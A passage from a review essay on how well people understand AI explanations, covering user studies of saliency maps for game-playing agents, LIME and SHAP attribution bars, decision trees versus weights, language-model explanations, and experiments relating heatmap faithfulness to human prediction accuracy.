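| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.84% | 70.95 |
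| Iyer and colleagues' formula | 24.60% | 102.26 |

The article does not report a significance test or the number of answers per condition. If each condition had 150 of the 600 answers, SARFA's lead over no map would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004), although answers from the same player are not fully independent.

SARFA beat the formula from Greydanus and colleagues by 32 percentage points, but comparison with the condition without a map shows that only half of that gap comes from SARFA helping players. The other half comes from the rival maps hurting their performance. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused people by highlighting unrelated pieces. The article's text describes maps from Iyer and colleagues' formula as marginally better than no map, but its figures show that they did the most harm.

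The chess result is compatible with the failure in Ms. Pacman because the tasks differed. The chess players already knew that Stockfish's goal was to win, and they needed to find one good move. For one queen sacrifice, SARFA highlighted the queen along with the rook and bishop that make the checkmate possible. A good player who knows that these three pieces matter has far fewer moves to check. In Ms. Pacman, people had to infer the agent's goal from features that could serve several goals.

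People and the agent also agreed more closely about what mattered in chess. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores predicted their choices with an area under the curve of 0.92, so a marked piece scored higher than an unmarked one about 92% of the time. This fits Towers and colleagues' view that saliency maps depend on such agreement, though their own data can't confirm it.

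As in the taxi study, better results with the agent's help don't show that the players understood the agent better. Puri and colleagues note that local explanations don't directly show how a model behaves in general.

### The case for objective tests

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation mainly by its actionability, or ability to change what people do. The right test depends on what the explanation is for. They class goal identification as a test for debugging and the chess experiment as a test of teamwork, in which the agent helps a person complete a task. For teams, they also suggest counting conflicts, such as when a person and an agent block each other's way or try to do the same job.

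Subgoals, such as reaching the nearest energy pill, fall between an agent's next action and its final goal. Asking people to identify these subgoals would reveal more about the agent's plan than forward simulation does, but researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true subgoal and might have to label states by hand.

Researchers could also have people choose which change to the situation would make the agent act differently. This task would suit SARFA better than goal identification does, since SARFA's maps are meant to show what the agent's choice of action depends on. The test would have to use changes whose effects aren't obvious from the map, such as moving a ghost instead of removing it.

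Gyevnar and Towers also propose that a bare description of the agent's next action can sometimes serve as the control condition. The sentence in the Ms. Pacman study was such a control, and SARFA scored about six points lower than it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. So there is no sign that people learned more about the goal from the map than from the name of the action.

They would still collect ratings, partly because comparing confidence with accuracy can expose misleading explanations, but they would not treat ratings as proof that an explanation works. Towers includes his own earlier survey of video explanations among the studies that relied on ratings alone.

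User studies of any kind remain uncommon in research on explaining reinforcement learning agents. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers, of which only 16 (22%) included one. Towers lists 44 such papers, of which 14 (32%) include a user study, though he doesn't present the list as complete.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that about 0.7% of all explainable AI papers include a human evaluation. The estimate is based on a search for terms such as "user experiment" and a check of 237 of the papers found, of which 54% contained a human evaluation. The search would miss user studies that the title, abstract and keywords don't mention, so the true share is probably higher. None of these counts shows how many studies measured understanding objectively. The 16 studies in the survey of agents also used widely varying methods, so it is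 hard to compare results for different explanations.

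## Tables of features: how people read attribution scores

Experiments on simpler prediction models, mostly classifiers, have varied the format of an explanation and the number of features in it separately, which studies of agents have rarely done. The inputs were usually rows of a table, with features such as a person's age, education and marital status. Each feature had a name and a value, so participants didn't have to work out what a bright patch on a screen meant.

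### LIME on film reviews and incomes

In the original tests of LIME, people compared, repaired or judged classifiers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME and four other methods helped people predict a classifier's output. They used one classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

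In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. They never saw explanations of the new cases, because LIME's display includes the predicted probability, which would give the answer away. The classifier was wrong on half of the new cases, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the true label. In a second test, participants saw a case and the classifier's prediction for it, then predicted the classifier's output after some of the features changed.

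Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points for the income classifier (p = 0.014) but by only 0.99 points for the review classifier (p = 0.83). The results for forward simulation alone combine the two classifiers, with a gain of 5.7 points that was not significant (p = 0.20).

The positive result for incomes is weaker than it looks. Thirty-two students took 39 tests, so only about four people tested each of the ten combinations of method and classifier. Even if none of the methods worked, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one of the ten p-values being 0.014 or lower.

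Another method combined LIME's explanation with three others. It raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.33 points, even though it included the explanation that had apparently helped the LIME group. The extra material may have made LIME's explanation harder to use, but judging by the published intervals, a difference this large between the two groups could also arise by chance (p ≈ 0.1). Participants liked the combination, rating it 5.1 out of 7 on the income data, second only to LIME at 5.4. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly.

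One of the reviews shows how LIME can mislead a careful reader. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each, on top of a constant of 0.91, which suggests that no single word mattered much. When three of those words were changed, the classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative.

### Two weights or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants used a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments with a weighted sum of either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some people in each group saw the weights, while the rest saw only the model's estimates. Both models gave the same rounded price for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

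People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices best. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than everyone else, including those who saw no weights and had only earlier examples to go by. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. This is good evidence that a long list of features can leave people worse off than no explanation. But people who saw eight weights had to multiply each one by its feature's value and add up the results, whereas attribution scores already give each feature's contribution.

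Seeing the model's weights also made people worse at correcting one of its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights lowered this price less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, a warning about the layout removed the difference.

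That doesn't show why people missed the problem, because a warning that names it should help whatever the reason. The later experiment also used only the two-feature model, and two weights are hardly too much to read. Perhaps people accepted the price more readily because the weights looked sensible.

### Four ways to read five bars

Neither study shows how people reason from the scores. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a classifier's decisions. Each case had five features. In the wine task, for example, these were vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol, and the classifier labelled each wine type 1 or type 2.

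Students saw LIME or SHAP scores as bars in one of two formats. Signed bars had a colour and a direction that showed which type the feature favoured. Unsigned bars showed only how strongly a feature supported the classifier's prediction, and features that counted against the prediction got a score of zero:

aᵣ⁺ = max(aᵣ, 0),

where aᵣ is the original score of feature r, positive if the feature supports the prediction.

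With signed bars, everyone settled on adding up the bars for each type and choosing the larger total. They often looked only at the longest bars unless the result was close.

Unsigned bars led to more varied reasoning. Some students still added up the bars, but they first had to guess from earlier cases which type each feature favoured. Others used the longest bars to decide which features to look at, then recalled a case with similar values. For example, when alcohol and sulphates had the longest bars and were both high, these students chose type 2 if an earlier wine like that had been type 2.

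A few students treated the scores as if they were the data. One concluded that a wine is type 1 whenever vinegar taint is more important than alcohol, without looking at how much of either the wine contained. Others gave up on the explanation and relied on a few features they thought mattered in every case, as people who were given no explanation did. One of them had used the importance scores a lot at first but stopped trusting them because they sometimes led to wrong answers.

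Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model of a human reader, which they also call CoAX. When this simulated reader relies on memory, the weight of a remembered case x′ in judging a new case x is

S(x, x′) = exp(−α d(x, x′)) / √Δt,

where d measures how much the feature values differ, α sets how quickly the weight falls with that difference, and Δt is the time since the reader saw the case. A case from four steps ago thus counts half as much as an equally similar one from the previous step. The probability of choosing a type is that type's share of the total weight. For readers who match cases on the longest bars, d covers only the features with those bars.

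### When signed and unsigned bars lead to different answers

Suppose the classifier labels a wine type 1. The table gives invented scores for this wine. Negative scores favour type 1 and positive scores favour type 2. The last column shows what a reader might assume from the unsigned bars.

| Feature | Signed score | Unsigned bar | Type the reader thinks it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar taint | −0.35 | 0.35 | type 2 |
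| pH | −0.15 | 0.15 | type 1 |
| Sulphur dioxide | −0.05 | 0.05 | type 1 |
| Sulphates | +0.10 | 0 | |
| Alcohol | +0.30 | 0 | |

A reader who sees the signed bars finds totals of 0.55 for type 1 and 0.40 for type 2, and correctly predicts type 1. The other reader remembers a wine with a similar vinegar taint that turned out to be type 2. High alcohol may have outweighed the vinegar in that wine, but the reader attributes the result to the vinegar. This reader's totals are then 0.35 for type 2 and 0.20 for type 1, which leads to a prediction of type 2.

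CoAX allows for some randomness in such a decision. It sets the probability of choosing type 2 at

P(type 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ζ Σ aᵣ⁺ yᵣ)),

where yᵣ is +1 if the reader thinks feature r favours type 2 and −1 if not, and ζ sets how strongly the total affects the choice. The sum here is 0.15. With ζ at 2.8, about the average that the researchers fitted to their participants, the reader picks type 2 about 60% of the time.

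The unsigned display leaves out everything that counts against the prediction, so all the visible bars favour the same type. A reader who knew this would need the direction of only one bar to know the direction of the rest. But the tutorial described the bars only as levels of importance, and at least one student mistakenly weighed visible bars against each other.

Many saliency maps, including those in the strategy-game study, show the size of every score but not its sign. In that format, alcohol would have a bar almost as long as vinegar taint's, and the reader would have to guess the direction of all five features.

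### What 335 people predicted

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online in three groups, which saw signed bars, unsigned bars or no explanation. Each person worked on one of three datasets, with ten training cases in each of two sessions. The two groups that saw bars then predicted some cases with the bars visible and others without them. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

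| Dataset and method | Never saw bars | Unsigned, hidden in test | Signed, hidden in test | Unsigned, visible | Signed, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, LIME | 68.4 | 73.7 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Forest type, SHAP | 58.0 | 58.6 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 94.7 |
| Wine, LIME | 61.3 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 83.8 |

People made the best predictions with visible signed bars on all three datasets. They did significantly better than with visible unsigned bars on the forest and wine datasets, but not on the income dataset, where they could draw on what they already knew.

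However, signed bars nearly give away the answer, a problem Hase and Bansal avoided by not explaining the test cases. A person can add up coloured bars without knowing how sulphates affect a wine's label, so the 94.7% for forests shows that people can read the display. It may be so high because SHAP's scores and constant, unlike LIME's, add up exactly to the classifier's output. But the experiment used different datasets for each method, so it can't separate the effect of SHAP from that of the forest data.

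The cases with hidden bars are a better test of understanding, and the benefit there is much less certain. On the forest data, people who had trained with signed bars did no better than people who had never seen any bars. According to the article's tables, training led to significantly better predictions without the bars in only one of the six comparisons, unsigned bars on the wine data, although the text states that it did so for both formats.

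The control group may have been too small to show a benefit. For every person given no explanation, the researchers assigned four to unsigned bars and two to signed bars, so the control group had only about 16 people per dataset. The 11-point advantage of signed bars on incomes could be real even though it wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers inferred each person's strategy from the version of CoAX that best matched their 18 answers in a test. When people could see unsigned bars, 37% to 39% of them seemed to add up the bars, depending on the dataset, and this group predicted best. Another 18% to 37% matched remembered cases on the features with the longest bars, and 3% to 7% treated the scores as data. The remaining 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. These shares exclude the 14% of participants whose answers looked random.

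Eighteen answers with two options each provide little data. CoAX also doesn't always describe the participants best. For signed bars, a small neural network scored 21.3 and CoAX 25.7 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, although the article marks CoAX as the best fit.

### Rules against weights

A fixed set of weights suits a model that adds up evidence, but not one in which a feature can count for or against a decision depending on another feature. Suppose an agent in a maze game goes north if an edible ghost is to the north or a dangerous one is to the south, and goes south otherwise. A decision tree can express that rule, but a weighted sum of the ghost's position and type can't, whatever the cutoff between north and south, because a ghost to the north attracts the agent if it is edible and repels it if it is dangerous.

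In *Rules or Weights*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared explanations given as decision trees with explanations given as weights. They first had 24 students think aloud, then tested 340 people online on wines and mushrooms, each described by six features. Participants saw a decision tree, a set of weights, or a random mix of both. The explanations were global, so the same tree or weights applied to every case. Someone who followed either one perfectly would have predicted the classifier's output 90% of the time. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

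For mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. The relationships in the mushroom data are less linear than in the wine data, which favours rules, but the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree.

For wines, people relying on memory scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with the tree. People who had learned the tree did much better when they could see it, at 74.8%, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. The students' comments suggest that this is because following a tree from memory requires exact thresholds, which people may mix up, while using weights requires only a rough idea of how each feature affects the prediction.

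This advantage may not carry over to LIME, which computes new weights for every case. A person can memorise one set of weights but not a new set for each decision. The experiment also lacked a group that saw no explanations, so it can't show how much either format taught people.

People found it harder to change one feature of a wine so that the classifier's decision would change. They succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. A tree appears to show exactly where the decision changes, but it only approximates the classifier, so crossing one of its thresholds may not change the classifier's decision.

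### Does a longer list overwhelm people?

Schleibaum and colleagues suspected that LIME's five maps gave taxi players too much to take in. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to study a similar question with tables of one to nine features. Without explanations, accuracy fell as the number of features grew. Unsigned bars reduced the decline, but with signed bars accuracy rose.

This test used only simulated readers, 100 for each condition, and the researchers present the results as hypotheses for later studies with people. They had fitted the simulated readers to people who saw five features. CoAX includes forgetting and limited attention, but not time pressure, tiredness or the temptation to give up. The test therefore can't show that real people would cope with nine bars. It does suggest that the format may matter more than the number of features, because a reader of signed bars can add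 the long ones and skip the rest.

Tests with people have given mixed results on whether simplicity helps. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people work out what various models would predict, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The apartment study also found a clear disadvantage to showing eight weights. But *Rules or Weights* found no significant difference when explanations were simplified from six weights to three, or from a three-level tree to a two-level one. That comparison had only about 28 people in each group, and the article doesn't report the size of the difference, so the longer explanations may still have done some harm.

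Time may account for part of the disagreement. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found in user studies that explanations with few features were best for forward simulation under time pressure, but no better than explanations chosen for their faithfulness when there was no time pressure. Limiting the number of features is therefore more likely to help someone playing against a clock than someone with time to study a decision.

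The taxi maps differ from all of these tables because players couldn't find the advised move just by adding up the colours. Someone who reads nine signed bars easily might therefore still struggle with five maps.

### Attributions put into words

Language models can explain their answers in their own words, which gives people an alternative to a list of scores. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two. Three small open language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A perturbation method found the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced each answer, and a template turned it into an explanation, for example that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence.

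A language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions in this experiment. It was given one question and the small model's answer, then predicted how the small model would answer another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
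|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Influential text, rewritten more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The fluent version did much worse than the plain template, so a more fluent explanation isn't necessarily more useful. But the gains may have little to do with understanding the model. The published prompts for GPT-5-mini don't include the passage, so an explanation that quotes a sentence from it can reveal the answer to the next question, which a single word rarely does. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points for one of the models, Llama 3.

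The reasoning has the same problem. Llama 3's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. So most of the reasoning's value came from information about the passage or the task, as Hong and Roth also conclude.

When another language model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted Llama 3's answers instead, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from the reasoning was still 17.9. If two language models can differ this much, neither is a safe substitute for people. Hong and Roth do not settle how closely such predictions match human understanding.

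### Language-model agents that act over many steps

A language-model agent may search the web, run programs and read the results many times before it finishes a task. Its last action can depend on the user's request, a document it found early on, or its own earlier reasoning. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines the problem of ranking these earlier parts of a run by how much they contributed to a given behaviour.

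*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores every observation and every action as a separate component. A 16-step run would therefore have 32 components, far more than the five or six features in the table experiments.

Ordinary attribution methods may not explain agents well enough to be worth showing to people. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that these methods ranked features consistently for single predictions but could not reliably diagnose what went wrong during an agent's run.

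Human tests of attribution scores for these agents seem to be lacking. *Atlas* (2026) describes a human study of a different kind of explanation. Fourteen participants each reviewed two long research runs, one in an ordinary chat workspace and one with a map of the run. The map showed what the agent did at each step and why, and which options it pursued, postponed or ruled out. It didn't score how much each step influenced a later action.

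Hase and Bansal's method would suit such a test. People could study several runs, with or without scores, then look at a new run and predict whether the agent would still take the same action if one document or tool result were removed. The researchers could check the predictions by rerunning the agent without that item, several times if its behaviour varied.

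## Time series: whether a more faithful explanation is better understood

Researchers who propose a new attribution method usually compare it with LIME and other methods by computing a faithfulness score for each. They tend to assume that people will understand a model better if the explanation more closely reflects what drives the model. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption by showing 200 people heatmaps of precisely controlled accuracy. People did worse when the heatmaps were badly misplaced, but even perfectly placed heatmaps helped only some of them. The heatmaps explained a simulated classifier of curves, not an agent.

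### Two ways to compute faithfulness

A deletion test removes an explanation's highest-ranked features one at a time and records the model's output after each removal. It is the reverse of the insertion test in the Atari benchmark. If those features matter to the model, its output falls quickly.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 0.9 probability of showing a wolf, mainly because of the snow. The picture has four patches: snow, muzzle, ears and trees. One explanation map ranks the snow as the most important patch, and another ranks it as the least important.

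| Patches deleted | Output, snow ranked first | Output, snow ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The first map is more faithful because its average is lower, even though most people would find a map that starts with the muzzle and ears more sensible. Researchers usually report the area under the curve of these outputs, which measures much the same thing as the average.

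The output can also fall because a picture with holes looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so some researchers retrain the classifier after each round of deletion. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) mention this remedy in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and add that the test favours methods that remove features in the same way as the test does. Huber and colleagues left deletion out of their Atari benchmark because it is so similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

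An overlap test compares the highlighted region with the region that really matters. Suppose the decisive region of a curve runs from point 101 to point 130, and a heatmap highlights points 110 to 139. The two regions share 21 points, so 70% of the highlighted region is correct. Another common measure, intersection over union, divides the shared points by all the points in either region, which gives 21/39, or 54%.

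Overlap tests compare an explanation with a known answer, which for photographs is often a box that someone has drawn around the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that the network may use different features from the ones people use. The wolf classifier relies on snow, which is mostly outside the box, so a faithful explanation of it would score badly.

It is safer to test explanations on data built so that the right answer is known. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers labelled reviews as positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. A model learned to tell them apart with over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. People sometimes use a model's attention scores, which are internal weights, as explanations. Yet the articles received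 only 8.6% of this model's total attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### A peak hidden in a curve

Baer and colleagues also used artificial data, so they knew which part of each curve determined its class. Each curve had 200 points and went up and down at random, with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. An added peak made the curve class A, and an added valley made it class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell without help which one determined the class.

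The heatmap highlighted part of the curve without showing which class the curve belonged to, so it couldn't give away the answer the way the signed bars for wines nearly did. The researchers wrote the classification rule themselves instead of using a trained model, so they knew the correct heatmap for every curve. They then moved the highlighted stretch left or right, at random, until 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the real peak or valley. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

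Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level. They predicted the class of 20 training curves and learned the right answer after each one, then predicted 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap | People | Correct predictions | Standard deviation (points) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
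| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with 70% and 55% overlap than with full overlap (p < 0.001 for both), and lower with 70% than with 85% (p = 0.006). It was also 6.6 points lower with 85% than with full overlap, but this comparison was inconclusive (95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher). This uncertainty matters for choosing between explanation methods, because Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real methods.

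Accuracy did not fall significantly further when overlap dropped from 70% to 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% overlap, below which more errors in the heatmap make little difference. But accuracy at 70% overlap was already only about four points above the 50% expected from guessing, so a steady decline with no threshold would level off at the same place.

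Heatmaps with 70% overlap were almost useless, even though they still covered 21 of the 30 important points. One possible reason is that moving the highlight changes the shape people see in it. A highlight too far to the right shows mostly the falling side of a peak or the rising side of a valley, and one too far to the left shows mostly the opposite side. Either shape could therefore appear as a rise or a fall, so anyone who looked only at the direction of the highlighted part would learn nothing about the class.

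Every group saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether a badly placed one is worse than none.

### Good predictions and wrong descriptions

The 51 people given perfect heatmaps averaged 69%, but 23 of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many of the others were close to guessing. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

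Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Even with a correct heatmap, people had to work out for themselves that what mattered was the difference between a peak and a valley. When asked what pattern the classifier used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heatmap, saying for example that the classifier focused on the "hot" areas. They may have had trouble with the format itself, like the readers who treated importance scores as the data.

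Some people also predicted well without correctly describing the rule. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the peaks or valleys, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or they may have understood more than they could put into words. Conversely, of the 17 people who named the right pattern after seeing heatmaps with 85% overlap, nine predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Some of them may have written a word like "peaks" without knowing how to apply it.

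Participants' ratings fell much less than their accuracy. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. The five ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect (r = 0.28 to 0.43). At the other levels, most correlations were close to zero.

For the two lowest levels, this was almost inevitable. If everyone had guessed on all 20 test curves, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of 11 points, nearly as much as the 12.5 and 13.1 in the table, and no rating can predict luck. The result for 85% overlap is more informative, because people in that group really differed in how well they predicted, and most of their ratings still didn't reflect it.

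### Why studies with images found no clear link

Earlier studies compared real attribution methods on photographs. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for three tasks and tested six methods. Participants studied pictures with a classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its output for new pictures without heatmaps. The researchers measured a method's usefulness as

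Utility = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them,

and combined the results of three rounds of training and testing.

The first task used wolves and huskies, with a classifier that relied on the background. Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34, and two other methods also helped significantly. Three methods helped in the second task, which used leaves from two plant families, but none helped in the third, which used two species of fox.

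Faithfulness didn't explain these differences. On the deletion test, the least useful methods for wolves and leaves were among the most faithful. But the evidence for a negative relationship is weak because there were only six methods to compare on each task. With six data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed with foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier used, but not which features of those parts mattered. A bright patch on an ear doesn't show whether the classifier used the ear's shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that methods helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

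Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 people whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. The researchers scored two kinds of heatmap by how well they matched boxes drawn around the objects. These scores were almost unrelated to people's accuracy, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22.

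Visual intuition probably hid much of any relationship in that study. The correlations covered only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so anyone who recognised the object could give the right answer whatever the heatmap showed. On everyday pictures, some of them altered to fool the classifier, people averaged 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 72.4% with no heatmap, and 72.1% with a heatmap that marked the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The box scores are also a poor measure of faithfulness, because they measure agreement with people.

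Colin and colleagues controlled for visual intuition better. Half of the wolf and husky predictions they showed were wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help. But once a heatmap draws attention to the background, people can see the snow for themselves, and a rough map is enough for that. With the curves, people had no such help if the highlight was in the wrong place.

Real methods also produce maps that look different, some with a few smooth patches and others with a scatter of dots, so a more faithful map may be harder to read. In the wolf task, simpler maps tended to be more useful. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the position of the highlight.

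*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) included LIME in a similar comparison. The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from one method. For 12 kinds of object, they estimated how often the classifier was right and predicted which pictures it would label correctly. The table includes 166 people.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
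|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM did best with people and on the insertion test of faithfulness, but Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that mostly highlights edges, did best on the deletion test of faithfulness. People were about equally satisfied with all three methods.

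LIME's disadvantage may come partly from the display. The original picture was clearly visible behind Grad-CAM's maps but only faintly behind LIME's, although everyone also saw the picture separately. Within the LIME group, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy, but better insertion scores were associated with worse ones. These relationships are hard to trust because the analysis accounted for differences between people but not for differences in difficulty among the 12 kinds of object.

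### From curves to agents

The curve experiment makes it likely that a badly misplaced saliency map would also hurt people's understanding of an agent, at least when they can't find the important feature by themselves. It is uncertain whether anything else from the experiment applies to agents. Each curve had one important region and the same simple rule applied every time, whereas an agent may respond to several objects at once, and what matters can change with every step. People also had time to study each curve, while viewers of the Pac-Man videos had to follow several new maps per second.

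An average faithfulness score can also hide how errors are distributed over an agent's decisions. A score of 70% could mean that every heatmap is slightly off, as in the experiment, or that seven in ten are perfect and three are useless. If people predict 69% correctly with perfect heatmaps and 50% with useless ones, they would average about 63% with the mixture, assuming the useless heatmaps don't prevent them from learning from the good ones. That is well above the 54.4% that people achieved when every heatmap was off by the same amount.

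Huber and colleagues point out that an agent's decision may depend on later rewards that can't be identified from the current state, so even a perfect map of the current screen may omit the reason for a move. This also makes faithfulness harder to check, since there is usually no known region to compare the map with.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, test explanations of agents by checking whether they correctly predict the agents' behaviour. The agents play Crafter, an open-world game that requires long-term planning, and language models explain their decisions. Another language model derives five predictions from each explanation, each consisting of a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take. A program makes the change and runs the agent. The score is the share of predictions that come true.

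Explanations from a language model alone scored only 0.14, although they got 0.99 for fluency. The team's method, FAX, scored 0.46. It splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. For example, if one claim is that the agent made a pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes a pickaxe. FAX has an advantage on this benchmark because the benchmark also uses edited states to test claims. Each explanation also leads to its own set of predictions, so the test may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims.

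This score is closer to forward simulation than a deletion score is, but a language model reads the explanations and makes the predictions. No one has tested whether people would make the same predictions from them.

The Breakout agent that read hint pixels would suit a version of the curve experiment with people, because researchers know where its useful information is. They could move each map's bright area away from the hints by set amounts and ask people to predict the agent's next move. They could compare maps that are all slightly off with a mixture of perfect and useless ones, and include a group that sees no maps.
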